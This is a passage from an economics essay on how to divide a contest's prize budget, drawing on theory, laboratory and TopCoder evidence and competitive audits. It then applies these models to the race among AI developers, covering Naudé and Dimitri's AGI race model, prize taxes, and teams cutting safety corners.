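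To open a gap of £1 between rank *r* and the rank below it, the designer must pay an extra £1 to each of the top *r* contestants, so gaps further down the ranking cost more. Drugov and Ryvkin show that, with *n* contestants, the incentive produced by each pound is 1/*n* times the expected hazard rate at the luck of the contestant in place *r* + 1, who is the best of those who miss out. In general, the designer should spend the whole budget on the one gap with the highest return, which means giving equal prizes to the contestants above that gap and nothing to the rest.

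If the hazard rate increases with luck, the return is highest at the top, and a single prize is best. Suppose luck is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The hazard rate at *x* is then 1/(1 − *x*), which rises from 2 at *x* = 0.5 to 10 at *x* = 0.9.

If the hazard rate decreases, the designer should give equal prizes to everyone except the last-placed contestant. The hazard rate decreases, for example, in a Pareto distribution where the chance of being luckier than *x* is 1/*x* for any *x* above 1. It equals 1/*x*, so it falls from 0.5 at *x* = 2 to 0.1 at *x* = 10. One contestant in ten has luck above 10, and one in a hundred has luck above 100. The luckiest contestant is often so far ahead that nobody could catch up by working a little harder, so a large first prize has little effect on effort. Researchers have found distributions of this kind in firm sizes and book sales.

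The table shows how much an extra unit of effort adds to a contestant's expected winnings when there are ten contestants and a budget of 1.

| Distribution of luck | Hazard rate | One prize | Nine equal prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Rises | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Exponential | Constant | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Pareto | Falls | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The wrong choice can therefore lose most of the incentive. A single prize gives nine times as much incentive as nine equal prizes in the uniform case, but only one-fifth as much in the Pareto case. With exponential luck, every division that gives nothing to last place gives the same incentive.

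Some hazard rates rise and then fall. Drugov and Ryvkin find that, with ten contestants, the best number of equal prizes is three for one distribution of this type and four or five for another. When the hazard rate rises and then falls, the best number of prizes never decreases as the number of contestants grows, and it is more than one if there are enough contestants. If good and bad luck are symmetric, fewer than half of the contestants should get a prize, so a single prize is best with four contestants or fewer.

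When luck follows a Gumbel distribution, the contest is a Tullock contest. The Gumbel distribution has a rising hazard rate, so a single prize is also best for identical contestants in a Tullock contest.

A single prize can be best in Drugov and Ryvkin's model even though costs are convex. This doesn't contradict Fang and colleagues. Their model has no luck, so identical contestants have to randomise, and a single prize makes their effort vary more. With enough luck, identical contestants all choose the same effort, so there is no variation to reduce. Convexity then affects how much effort a given incentive produces, but not which division of the prize budget gives the strongest incentive.

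Designers rarely know the distribution of luck. *Robust Tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2025) derives the division that produces the most effort under the worst possible distribution, given a limit on how widely luck can vary. That division gives a prize to every rank except the last, with a separate, larger prize at the top. In small contests it is close to winner-take-all. In very large ones, if the average prize is £100, the median contestant gets about £69 and a contestant at the 99th percentile gets about £461.

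With quadratic costs, a designer who doesn't know how luck affects the contest and chooses a single prize instead could lose up to 35.5 percent of effort with four contestants and up to 98.9 percent with ten. These are upper limits for the worst case, but the risk of a single prize grows sharply with the number of contestants.

### When contestants can drop out

In the models above, each contestant chooses its effort once, but a team in a research race can see that it is falling behind and give up. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) studies this kind of contest with two contestants. Each pays a running cost for as long as it stays in, and chooses between steady progress and a gamble that might move it forwards or backwards. Either may succeed at any moment, though the leader is more likely to, and the first success ends the contest.

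In equilibrium, the follower gambles even if the gamble is worse than steady progress on average, because steady progress would never close the gap. If the gap becomes too large, the follower drops out. The designer wants success as soon as possible, so wants to keep the follower in the contest as long as possible.

Let the leader succeed at rate λ₁ and the follower at the lower rate λ₂. *B* is the budget and *k* is each contestant's running cost. Liu finds:

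- If (λ₁ + λ₂)*B*/2 is less than *k*, the winner should get the whole budget.
- If (λ₁ + λ₂)*B*/2 is more than *k*, the designer should split the budget almost equally, with slightly more for the winner.

Suppose the leader has a success rate of 0.3 a year, the follower has a rate of 0.1, and each pays £10 million a year to stay in. The threshold is a budget of £50 million. With £60 million, the designer can offer two prizes of about £30 million. Their combined success rate is 0.4 a year, so the follower can expect to earn about £12 million a year. That is more than its yearly costs of £10 million, so it never drops out.

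With a £40 million budget, even an equal split would give the follower only £8 million a year, less than its costs. The follower would stay only for the chance of taking the lead, so the designer should make the lead as valuable as possible by giving everything to the winner.

In the previous models, there was no reason to offer a second prize with two contestants, because the loser would collect it without trying. In Liu's model, a contestant who drops out gets nothing, so the second prize gives the follower a reason to keep going. The result also depends on the designer's goal, because Liu's designer rewards only one form of effort, staying in the contest. Nearly equal prizes might work badly if contestants could stay in while doing very little.

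### Risk aversion and minimum standards

A risk-averse contestant values the first £1,000 more than the next, so splitting one large prize into several moderate ones raises its total value to contestants. According to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), Glazer and Hassin showed in 1988 that the designer should then give equal prizes to everyone except the contestant with the lowest effort. If three identical contestants have linear costs and value a prize at the square root of its size, two prizes of £50 produce about 41 percent more total effort than one prize of £100.

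Equal prizes are no longer best when abilities differ. Olszewski and Siegel apply the same square-root values to a very large contest with linear costs and evenly spread abilities, and find that the bottom half of the field should get nothing while prizes in the top half should rise steadily to six times the average. Loss aversion can also favour more prizes when luck affects the ranking. In an example from *The psychology of prizes* (2024), the best number of prizes rises from seven to eleven as contestants become more loss averse.

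Sharing the budget can be better than giving a single prize when contestants must meet a minimum effort, even with linear costs and no risk aversion. In *Allocation of Prizes in Contests with Participation Constraints*, Sela and Megidish find that if the minimum is high enough, it may be better to share the budget equally among everyone who meets it. In the three-contestant example, with a minimum effort of 1, expected total effort is about 0.87 with a single prize and 1.09 with equal sharing. Under equal sharing, nobody does more than the minimum, but 36 percent of types take part, compared with 22 percent under a single prize. With a minimum of 0.5, the single prize is better, giving an expected total of 1.19 compared with 1.13 for equal sharing.

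All of these totals are below the 1.36 that a single prize produces with no minimum, so in this example a designer would need another reason to set the minimum, such as a quality standard.

When luck also affects performance, the hazard rate again determines the best division. *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) finds that a single prize is best if the hazard rate rises, and equal prizes for everyone who meets the standard are best if it falls.

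### Conditions and best divisions

In every row of the table except the two on dropping out, the designer wants to maximize total effort. In those two, the designer wants success as early as possible.

| Conditions | Best division of the budget |
|---|---|
| Linear or concave costs, private ability | Single first prize |
| Convex costs, private ability, few contestants | Single first prize if abilities vary widely; otherwise several prizes, such as 63 and 37 percent in Moldovanu and Sela's example |
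| Convex costs, very many contestants, first unit of effort almost free | Prizes for nearly everyone, rising steeply towards the top |
| Convex costs, identical contestants, no luck | Equal prizes for all but the last |
| Luck with a rising hazard rate, identical contestants | Single first prize |
| Luck with a falling hazard rate, identical contestants | Equal prizes for all but the last |
| Luck with an unknown distribution, identical contestants | Prizes for all but the last, with a larger first prize |
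| Two contestants who can drop out, small budget | Single first prize |
| Two contestants who can drop out, larger budget | Two nearly equal prizes |
| Risk aversion, linear costs, identical contestants | Equal prizes for all but the last |
| High minimum effort, linear costs, private ability | Possibly equal shares for everyone who meets the minimum |

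## Do people in real contests respond to prizes as the theory says?

On average people respond to prizes much as the theory predicts, but individual contestants often don't. *Workaholics and Dropouts in Organizations* (Müller and Schotter, 2010) found this in a laboratory test of Moldovanu and Sela's model, in which subjects competed for one or two prizes with linear or convex costs.

In the model, effort rises smoothly with ability, but the subjects' effort looked more like a step. Those with low ability did little or nothing, while those with high ability worked harder than the equilibrium predicts. These departures offset each other, so aggregate effort was consistent with the theory.

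A designer who wants only high total effort could therefore rely on the theory, at least for contests like these, but one who needs reasonable effort from weaker contestants would get less from them than the theory predicts.

Other researchers have also seen contestants drop out, and Mermer (2022) lists several cases in *Over-workers and Drop-Outs in Competitions*. In a 1992 experiment by Andrew Schotter and Keith Weigelt, subjects with high costs gave up even when they could not expect to lose money by competing. Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy watched schoolchildren run races, and some stopped once they clearly had no chance. In an experimental research and development race, Patrizia Sbriglia and John Hey found that leaders invested more to make sure of winning and laggards quit.

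### Why fear of disappointment could split the field

Müller and Schotter suggest loss aversion as the explanation. In Mermer's version, contestants are disappointed when they get less than they expected, and their effort changes both what they expect and their chance of winning.

Suppose a contestant wins a prize *V* with probability *P* and otherwise gets nothing. Before the cost of effort, the contest is worth:

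PV − ΛP(1 − P)V

Λ measures the strength of loss aversion. The second term is the expected disappointment, which is greatest when the chance of winning is one half and zero when the result is certain.

With a prize of £100 and Λ = 1.5, one more percentage point is worth about £2.20 to a contestant with a 90 percent chance of winning, because it makes the feared disappointment less likely. Without loss aversion, it would be worth £1. For a contestant with a 10 percent chance, one more percentage point is worth about minus 19p, because it raises hopes more than it raises winnings. The 10 percent chance as a whole is also worth less than nothing to this contestant, who would refuse it even if it required no effort.

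Mermer applies this to the earlier three-contestant example with linear costs. The table shows what happens to effort as loss aversion increases.

| Λ | Ablest type, one prize | Median type, one prize | Expected total, one prize | Expected total, two equal prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.55 | 0.30 | 1.36 | 1.16 |
| 0.8 | 1.66 | 0.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 1.5 | 1.76 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

Contestants start to drop out when Λ exceeds 1. When Λ is 1.5 and there is a single prize, everyone with *c* above 0.71 drops out, or 58 percent of types. With two equal prizes, only those with *c* above about 0.91 drop out, or 18 percent.

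This makes two equal prizes better than one once Λ passes about 0.7, even though costs are linear and nobody has dropped out yet. Mermer finds that further prizes are more likely to help when contestants are more loss averse, when their abilities are closer together, and when more of them compete for the same prizes.

A designer shouldn't necessarily try to bring everyone in. Ryvkin and Wu find that when identical contestants are strongly loss averse, some stay out even under the scheme that guarantees the most effort. A larger prize for last place makes entry more attractive but leaves less money to reward those who do better.

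Loss aversion explains how effort varied with ability in Müller and Schotter's results better than it explains total effort. In the example, a Λ of 0.8 raises the ablest type's effort by only 8 percent and cuts total effort by about a quarter. But Müller and Schotter's able subjects exceeded the predicted effort by enough to make up for the subjects who dropped out. Something else, such as the pleasure of winning, probably also raised the able subjects' effort.

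### Other laboratory contests

Several other experiments have found more effort than the theory predicts. Barut, Kovenock and Noussair (2002), in *A Comparison of Multiple-Unit All-Pay and Winner-Pay Auctions Under Incomplete Information*, ran 23 sessions of auctions with several items for sale. In the all-pay auctions, bids correspond to effort and the items to equal prizes. These auctions raised more money than they would have in equilibrium with risk-neutral bidders, and about as much as auctions in which only the winners paid.

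A 1999 version of the same paper compares two prizes with four, using six bidders per session and three sessions for each number of prizes. If bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the theory predicts the same revenue either way. With two prizes, the expected revenue is twice the expected third-highest value, or 2 × 4/7. With four, it is four times the expected fifth-highest value, or 4 × 2/7. Both come to about 1.14. In the experiment, two prizes raised more revenue than four.

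The auctioneer gave away twice as many items in the four-prize sessions as in the two-prize sessions. A designer with a fixed budget would have to halve the value of each prize to offer four instead of two, which should reduce bids further. The result therefore favours concentrating the budget, though it comes from only 18 bidders in each group and does not directly compare one prize with two.

Noussair and Silver (2006), in *Behavior in all-pay auctions with incomplete information*, studied all-pay auctions with a single prize. Revenue was again significantly above the prediction, but bids moved towards equilibrium levels as bidders gained experience.

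A designer can also divide a budget over time. Klein and Schmutzler (2021), in *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, compared small prizes awarded repeatedly with one large prize that took past performance into account. The large prize produced more effort, as their model predicted, but by less than expected. Contestants who had fallen behind were intimidated when there was a single prize, but with repeated prizes they worked harder than leaders who had made the same effort in the first period.

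This is some support for a second prize in contests where people can see that they are losing. But the single large prize still did better, even though the people who were behind were intimidated.

### What programmers do when they face more or stronger rivals

Outside the laboratory, prizes can have a large effect on how much people work. In the workplace experiment reported in *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?* (Miller, Petrie and Segal, 2019), adding a tournament prize increased work time and effort by over 80 percent. Effort was similar under piece rates, so the gain came from paying for results, not specifically from rivalry.

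Programming contests show how the response varies with skill. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) studies 2,775 contestants in 755 contests run between 2005 and 2007 by TopCoder, a company that obtains software through competitions. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and automated tests scored their programs for correctness and speed. The top two in each contest won cash, averaging $110 per winner.

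TopCoder randomly split the entrants at each event into virtual rooms of at most 20 people, and each room was a separate contest. Room size depended on how the total number of entrants happened to divide. This let Boudreau and colleagues compare similar programmers who faced different numbers of rivals.

Moldovanu and Sela's model predicts that an extra rival affects contestants differently depending on their ability. In the three-contestant example with one prize, adding a fourth contestant raises the ablest type's effort from 1.55 to 1.64, because a close rival is now more likely. The median type's effort falls from 0.30 to 0.15. The effort of a contestant with *c* = 0.9 falls only from 0.04 to 0.01, because it was already low.

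The programmers followed this pattern. When the number of competitors in a room rose from 17 to 19, the scores of the least skilled barely changed, those in the middle scored lower, and the most skilled scored higher. Fewer than 5 percent of the observations were at skill levels high enough for the added competition to raise scores.

*Motives, Gender, and Experience* (2025) studies the effect of stronger rivals, rather than more rivals, using 1,677 coders in 38 TopCoder matches. TopCoder puts coders into two divisions by skill rating. Coders just above the cut-off are among the weakest in the upper division, while those just below it are almost equally skilled but face much easier opponents. Comparing the two groups isolates the effect of the opposition. The paper confirms that contestants reduce their effort against much stronger opponents.

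Neither study compares a single first prize with a divided one, so they support the theory's account of incentives but don't test its advice about dividing prizes. Boudreau and colleagues simulated other prize divisions, but a simulation based on the model can't show whether the model is right about them. Cash was also only part of the reward, because a good TopCoder rating impressed employers such as Google and NASA, and contestants valued the status. Third place won no cash but was still worth more than tenth, so the total rewards were divided more evenly than the cash was.

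### Inspections that depend on how firms compare

A regulator can also use competition to decide which firms to inspect. The fixed budget is then a number of inspections, which firms compete to avoid. This is closer to a penalty for coming last than to a prize for coming first.

Suppose a regulator can inspect one of four firms. Each firm saves £1 for every £1 of taxable income or pollution it hides, and pays a fine of £3 for every £1 the regulator finds. If the regulator chooses at random, a firm that hides £100 has a 25 percent chance of a £300 fine. It saves £100 and pays an average fine of £75, so it gains £25 on average, and every firm hides as much as it can.

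Now suppose the regulator can estimate each firm's share of the total amount hidden, and sets the firm's chance of inspection equal to that share. If all four firms hide £100, each still gains £25 on average. But a firm that hides only £70 cuts its chance of inspection to 19 percent, and its average gain rises to about £30. Under random inspection, the same change would have reduced its gain to £17.50. Each rival has the same reason to hide less, and in equilibrium nobody hides anything, although the regulator still carries out only one inspection.

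Gilpatric, Vossler and McKee (2011), in *Regulatory enforcement with competitive endogenous audit mechanisms*, developed and tested two schemes of this kind, which compare firms by what they disclose or by imperfect signals of their efforts to comply. Compliance was higher than under random audits, with no more audits.

Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan (2016), in *Regulatory performance of audit tournaments and compliance observability*, also compared random audits with a tournament in which a firm's chance of inspection rose with its estimated underreporting. The tournament improved compliance, but a majority of participants still misreported in most periods. Letting participants see one another's identities, output and compliance decisions had no significant effect on output or reporting, so the improvement seems to have come more from the odds of inspection than from embarrassment.

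A firm can truthfully report that it has polluted too much, so honest reporting is not the same as good conduct. Goeschl, Oestreich and Soldà (2021), in *Competitive vs. Random Audit Mechanisms in Environmental Regulation*, separated the two in an experiment where 131 participants chose how much to emit and how much to report. Competitive audits always produced more truthful reports than random ones. The published version, *Compliance and Truthfulness* (2023), examines whether emissions met the regulator's targets and finds that a competitive scheme, unlike a random one, can use what participants know about one another's emissions.

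These schemes require the regulator to have some idea of who is hiding the most. *A Competitive Audit Selection Mechanism with Incomplete Information* (2019) tests a version that selects taxpayers for audit using only the incomes they declare. This version still significantly increased compliance compared with giving everyone an equal chance of an audit.

*Using competition to stimulate regulatory compliance* (Gilpatric, Vossler and Liu, 2015) studies another variant, in which participants' compliance decisions determine who is targeted for future audits, with poor compliance leading to closer scrutiny.

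Competitive audits have an advantage over prizes when contestants are inclined to give up. A weak contestant that does nothing in a prize contest loses only its chance of a prize, but under competitive audits a firm that makes no effort to comply becomes first in line for inspection.

### From students and programmers to large firms

The evidence is most useful for showing which way people respond. Theory, laboratory experiments and programming contests all suggest that strong competition discourages contestants who have little chance of winning. This could apply to firms too, since their managers can also work out that second-best will earn nothing. The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over from a $110 prize to decisions worth billions of dollars.

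Loss aversion is the hardest part to transfer from experiments to companies. Shareholders who own many companies may care little if one of them loses, which would favour the standard theory and a single prize. But managers who could lose their jobs over a public defeat may behave much like Müller and Schotter's subjects. None of these experiments settles which effect is stronger. A firm might also drop out for other reasons, such as running costs it can no longer justify.

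Large firms can analyse a contest more carefully than a student in a laboratory, which should bring them closer to the equilibrium. But Noussair and Silver's bidders improved through repetition, and a firm might face a major safety contest only once a year. A small group of developers with public products and published test results can also often tell which of them is the favourite, unlike the contestants in Moldovanu and Sela's model.

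These experiments don't address a further problem with having only a few contestants. In the inspection example, four firms gain £25 each if they all hide £100 and nothing if they are all honest, so they would all be better off agreeing to keep hiding the same amount. Anonymous laboratory subjects would struggle to make such an agreement, but four large companies that deal with the same regulator every year might manage it without discussing it. They could also lobby to change the rules or challenge them in court.

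The audit experiments have the structure closest to the regulator's problem, because participants report to an authority that compares them, but their participants are no more like the regulated firms than those in the other experiments. The results still give good reason to expect that a regulator with few inspectors would get more from choosing which firms to inspect by comparing them than from choosing at random, provided the firms compete.

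## Is the race to build more capable AI a contest of this kind?

The capability race is an all-pay contest, but closer to a Tullock contest than to an all-pay auction, because the developer with the most chips and researchers may still pick the wrong approach and lose.

Economists model research competitions in two main ways, described in Keller's review of the field. In an innovation tournament, firms compete to have the best innovation by a fixed date, and a larger prize raises the expected quality of the winning innovation. In a patent race, firms compete to be the first to reach a fixed standard, and a larger prize shortens the expected wait. AI development has elements of both. Developers try to offer the best model at any given time, and some also hope to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match human intelligence on any kind of problem.

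Baye and Hoppe's equivalence with Tullock contests, mentioned earlier, covers both kinds of competition.

### Why an innovation tournament works like a raffle

In the tournament, each firm decides how many ideas to pay for. The quality of each idea is random, and the firm with the best idea wins. Erkurt and Ozdenoren (2026) give an example of this kind of competition: AI laboratories searching over model architectures, the basic designs of their models. In their version, a laboratory makes its attempts one after another, while in the tournament a firm chooses the number of ideas at the start.

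Suppose firm A pays for six ideas and firm B for four. Each of the ten ideas is equally likely to be the best, so A wins 60 percent of the time. In general, if firm *i* buys *xᵢ* ideas and all firms together buy *X*, its chance of winning is:

Pᵢ = xᵢ / X

This is the formula for the simplest Tullock contest, with the number of ideas each firm tries as its effort. It holds whether most ideas are mediocre or good, as long as every firm draws from the same pool.

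If the prize is a fixed sum, the tournament and the Tullock contest are the same game. If the winner instead earns whatever its idea is worth, the tournament is a Tullock contest whose prize depends on everyone's effort, because the expected value of the best idea grows with the total number of ideas. If each idea is equally likely to be worth anything between nothing and £110 million, the best of ten is worth £100 million on average, and the best of twenty about £105 million.

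### How a patent race becomes a Tullock contest

In the patent race, each firm pays for its research at the start, and its spending determines how likely it is to make the discovery in any given year. Let *xᵢ* be firm *i*'s discovery rate and *X* the sum of all the rates. The conversion then takes three steps:

1. Firm *i* is the first to make the discovery with probability xᵢ/X.
2. The average wait for a discovery is 1/X years, so more total effort brings it forward.
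3. A discovery worth *v* on the day it happens is worth less at the start of the race, because the money arrives later. With an interest rate of *r*, its average value at the start is v × X/(X + r).

Multiplying the chance of winning by the value of the prize gives the firm's expected winnings:

(xᵢ / X) × (vX / (X + r)) = v·xᵢ / (X + r)

The first factor is the Tullock formula again, and the second is a prize that grows with total effort.

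Suppose the discovery is worth £100 million, the interest rate is 10 percent, and each £10 million of research buys a discovery rate of 0.1 a year. Firm A spends £30 million and firm B spends £20 million, so their rates are 0.3 and 0.2. A has a 60 percent chance of being first. The average wait is two years, and after discounting, the prize is worth about £83.3 million at the start. A's expected winnings are 60 percent of that, or £50 million.

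### How a rival's effort hurts and helps

The equivalence separates two effects of a rival's effort. More effort by firm B hurts firm A by lowering A's chance of winning, but it also helps A by making the prize more valuable, either by improving the best idea or by leading to an earlier discovery.

If B raises its spending from £20 million to £30 million, A's chance of winning falls from 60 to 50 percent. At the old value of the prize, this costs A £8.3 million. But the discovery now comes sooner, which raises the prize to about £85.7 million and gives A back £1.2 million. Overall, A loses £7.1 million.

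B has no reason to care about A's loss, so the firms spend more than would maximize their joint profit. In equilibrium each spends about £24 million, and the discovery takes about two years. If they merged, they would spend a total of £22 million, wait more than twice as long on average, and increase their joint profit from £34 million to £47 million. As more firms competed, total spending would approach £90 million, the level at which no firm would make a profit.

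The merged firm's choice isn't necessarily better for the public. Customers may gain more from an early discovery than the discoverer can charge them, which would justify moving faster. A dangerous discovery may also harm them, and none of these firms takes that harm into account.

### What the equivalence leaves out

Baye and Hoppe's result doesn't show how to divide a prize, and Moldovanu and Sela's theorem doesn't apply here, because dividing a prize has different effects when luck matters.

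Suppose, for example, that three identical contestants compete in the all-pay auction described earlier. They spend an average of £100 in total whether the designer offers one prize of £100 or two of £50. If they instead compete by buying ideas at £1 each, and the designer ranks them by their best idea, they spend about £67 in total with one prize and about £42 with two equal prizes. A single prize leads to more spending here even though the contestants are equally able, as Drugov and Ryvkin's work on luck implies.

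The patent race model also assumes that firms pay in advance. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde published a version in 1980 in which firms pay as they go and stop when somebody makes the discovery. A rival's effort then saves a firm money by ending the race sooner, so the formula above no longer gives the firm's payoff. AI developers pay in both ways, because they commit to data centres years ahead but can cut spending on staff and electricity at any time.

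Players in these models also don't adjust their effort after seeing who is ahead. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports laboratory races in which players had that information. They invested most when tied, less when leading and least when behind. They also invested more after a round in which knowledge had spilled over between them. A close race between AI developers who learn from one another's work could therefore be more intense than the one-shot formula predicts, and a race with a clear leader could be less intense than it predicts.

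### A contest model of the race for AGI

The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri built a model specifically of a race for AGI, which they published in 2020. In their two-team version, team *i* invests *xᵢ* and wins with probability:

pᵢ = aᵢ · xᵢ / (bᵢ + x₁ + x₂)

Here *aᵢ* is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows, and *bᵢ* measures how hard the research is. If *bᵢ* is above zero, a team may fail to reach *aᵢ* even without a rival. This constant has the same role as the interest rate in the patent race, which was also added to total effort in the denominator of expected winnings.

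The prize is worth 1, and each unit of investment costs team *i* an amount *cᵢ*. Naudé and Dimitri assume that teams want the best possible chance of winning, provided they don't expect to lose money. A team therefore keeps investing until its expected profit is zero, which happens when total investment by both teams reaches:

ρᵢ = aᵢ/cᵢ − bᵢ

ρ is the competition coefficient. Suppose *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.1 for both teams, while *a* is 0.4 for team 1 and 0.3 for team 2. Then ρ is 3 for team 1 and 2 for team 2. Team 1 invests 3, and team 2 stays out because it would lose money on any investment. Team 1 has a 30 percent chance of building AGI and, on average, only breaks even.

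Naudé and Dimitri conclude that only the most competitive teams will take part, and that there are unlikely to be very many serious contenders, with their estimate at about half a dozen. They find this mildly reassuring because earlier work had linked more teams to more danger.

The conclusion depends heavily on what the teams want. Naudé and Dimitri show that the weaker team may enter if the stronger one maximises profit, because the stronger team then stops investing sooner. With the numbers above, the possibilities are:

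| What the teams want | Team 1 invests | Team 2 invests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both want to win | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Team 1 wants profit, team 2 wants to win | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Both want profit | 0.96 | 0.47 | About 1.4 |

In the second row, team 2 has a slightly better chance of building AGI than team 1, despite its weaker technology. The first row has the fewest competitors but the most investment. A single team that is determined to win invests as much as an unlimited number of profit-seeking firms would, so the number of teams is a poor measure of the race's intensity.

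### A second prize that makes the race faster

Naudé and Dimitri also let a team earn what they call a second prize for an intermediate result, an advanced AI that falls short of AGI. If this prize is worth α and a team's highest chance of reaching only the intermediate result is *d*, the team behaves as if its *a* had risen to *a* + α*d*.

With α = 0.4 and *d* = 0.5, team 1's effective *a* rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and its investment rises from 3 to 5. Its chance of building AGI rises from 30 to 33 percent because the same research leads to both results.

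This doesn't contradict the rule that a second prize reduces effort when costs are linear, because in Moldovanu and Sela's model the designer has to take the second prize from the first. Here the second prize is extra money. Both teams could earn it by reaching the intermediate result, so it isn't reserved for the team that finishes second.

If a designer cut the reward for AGI from 1 to 0.6 to pay for this prize, team 1 would still invest 3.4, more than it did at the start. The intermediate result is easier to reach than AGI, so the team expects to win more in total. In this model, a team's investment depends on how much it expects to win, regardless of which achievement earns the money.

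Naudé and Dimitri nonetheless recommend intermediate prizes to make the race safer, arguing that they would raise the investment needed to compete and so keep some teams out. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that such prizes make AGI more likely and public control more urgent. An intermediate prize would help only if the extra investment went into making AI safer, but in their model investment has only one use.

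Naudé and Dimitri's proposal for public procurement partly answers this objection. A government that pays for AI research can attach conditions, such as limits on a system's autonomy, and can also fund complementary technology. It could coordinate the teams to avoid duplicated work. Naudé and Dimitri accept that the full version of this proposal would amount to nationalising AGI. It would also largely replace the contest, so the question of how to divide the prize would no longer arise.

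They also propose a tax on the winner that depends on how friendly its AGI is to human interests. The government would score friendliness from 0 to 1 and charge a higher rate for a lower score, up to 100 percent for the worst. With a tax rate of *t*, the competition coefficient becomes:

ρᵢ = (1 − t)aᵢ/cᵢ − bᵢ

In the example, a 25 percent tax cuts team 1's investment from 3 to 2, and a 75 percent tax cuts it to zero.

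These figures show that a tax can slow the race, but not that it would make AGI friendlier. Teams in the model choose how much to invest, not how friendly to make the result, so they can't respond to the tax by taking more care. A more basic weakness of taxing the finished product is that, in the worst outcomes, the AGI or whoever controls it would be beyond the reach of a tax collector. To prevent those outcomes, a government would have to charge developers for risk before anything went wrong.

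### Would dividing the commercial prize slow the race?

In Moldovanu and Sela's model with linear costs, a government that wants less lobbying should split the prize money equally between two prizes. The same rule suggests that the runner-up in AI development should earn as much as the winner, which might appeal to people who want development to slow down, partly because haste may make it less safe.

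The rule applies only when the designer can award at most two prizes and there are at least three contestants. A designer who could pay everyone would minimise effort by giving them all the same amount, since nobody would then have a reason to compete. With only two equal prizes, contestants still compete to finish in the top two.

The table compares this with other ways to change the prizes. The first column of figures uses Moldovanu and Sela's three-contestant example with private abilities and linear costs. The second uses the three identical firms that buy ideas. In both, total effort with a single prize is set at 100.

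| Change to the single prize | All-pay auction | Buying ideas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Give half to the runner-up | 85 | 63 |
| Tax away half | 50 | 50 |
| Tax away half and share the money equally among all three | 50 | 50 |
| Leave it alone and add a second prize half its size | 135 | 113 |

Dividing the prize slows the contest, but taxing the prize slows it more. A government that taxed the winner and gave the proceeds to the runner-up would undo much of the slowdown from the tax. If it subsidised second place from other funds, it would speed the race up.

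### Computing power and progress

The table assumes linear costs, and whether that is right depends on what the public wants to slow down. Suppose effort means computing power, which each developer buys at a constant price. Suppose too that progress grows with the square root of computing power, so that twice the progress takes four times as much of it. Costs are then linear in computing power but convex in progress. The same contest gives different answers for the two:

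| Measure | One prize | Two equal prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power used | 1.36 | 1.16 |
| Total progress by all three developers | 1.72 | 1.78 |
| Computing power used by the leader | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Progress by the leader | 0.89 | 0.73 |

Two equal prizes reduce the total computing power used but slightly increase total progress, as in the earlier example with convex costs. The leader still makes less progress, which matters most if the danger comes from the most capable system in the world. If the danger depends instead on how many developers have a moderately dangerous system, equal prizes could increase it.

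The increase in total progress would be larger if the developers were equally able and knew it. By Fang and colleagues' result, a winner-take-all prize would then produce the slowest race of all the divisions that give last place nothing.

Sharing can also keep contestants from giving up, as in Liu's model of a race with dropouts. In an article from Columbia Business School, the economist Marina Halac describes another way this can happen. When contestants don't know whether a problem has a solution, they become pessimistic as time passes without a success, and eventually quit. An organiser can keep them working by hiding the lack of success, but not if the winner takes everything, because a contestant who hears nothing then worries that somebody has already won. A shared prize reduces that worry. Halac and her co-authors found that secrecy and sharing together can produce more innovation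 than a public winner-take-all contest. This may also apply to AI developers, who keep much of their research secret and don't know how far current methods will take them.

A smaller prize reduces effort in all the simple models above, while dividing the prize more equally does so only under particular conditions. The models therefore give more support to slowing the race by shrinking the prize than by dividing it more equally.

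### Who could change the prizes?

No single authority sets the prizes in the capability race, but governments influence some of them. As customers, they can split a contract between two suppliers. Moldovanu and Sela note that the runner-up in a procurement contest often becomes a second source. Whether this slows the race depends on where the money comes from, because splitting an existing contract reduces the winner's prize, while signing an additional one adds a prize.

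Governments also hand out valuable rights, such as radio spectrum and patents. In the 1990s the US Federal Communications Commission promised slices of spectrum to companies that developed innovative services. It offered this reward to three companies in 1992, in effect choosing the number of prizes. Naudé and Dimitri point out that if patents covered inventions made by an AGI, the first company to build one would gain even more, and more teams would enter the race. A government that refused such patents would shrink the first prize without collecting a tax.

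Competition law could narrow the gap between first and second place, for example by stopping the leading company from tying its customers to its products. Developers could also agree in advance to share the profits from AGI. They would have good reason to, as the merged firm in the patent race shows, but competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to compete less hard.

Each of these measures applies only where the government that adopts it has authority. If one country taxes its leading developer, a foreign rival competes for the same prize with a better chance of winning. Naudé and Dimitri think taxes need to be coordinated globally, but they don't consider this urgent because only a handful of countries do most of the advanced research. The small number of countries makes an agreement easier to negotiate, but it also means that one country's refusal could defeat it.

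The developers are also competing for more than money. Some founders want to be the people who build AGI, and some governments want the military advantage it might bring. A tax can't take half of either and give it to the runner-up.

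## How does competition over capability affect safety effort?

Competition over capability usually reduces safety effort if safety work slows developers down. A developer that does less safety work gets the whole benefit of finishing sooner but shares the added danger with everyone else. Naudé and Dimitri's model can't show this effect because its teams choose only how much to invest.

### Why each team cuts corners

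*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a model that many later studies of AI races build on. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster.

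A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Unlike in an all-pay contest, a team that cuts corners and loses suffers no harm from doing so, because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

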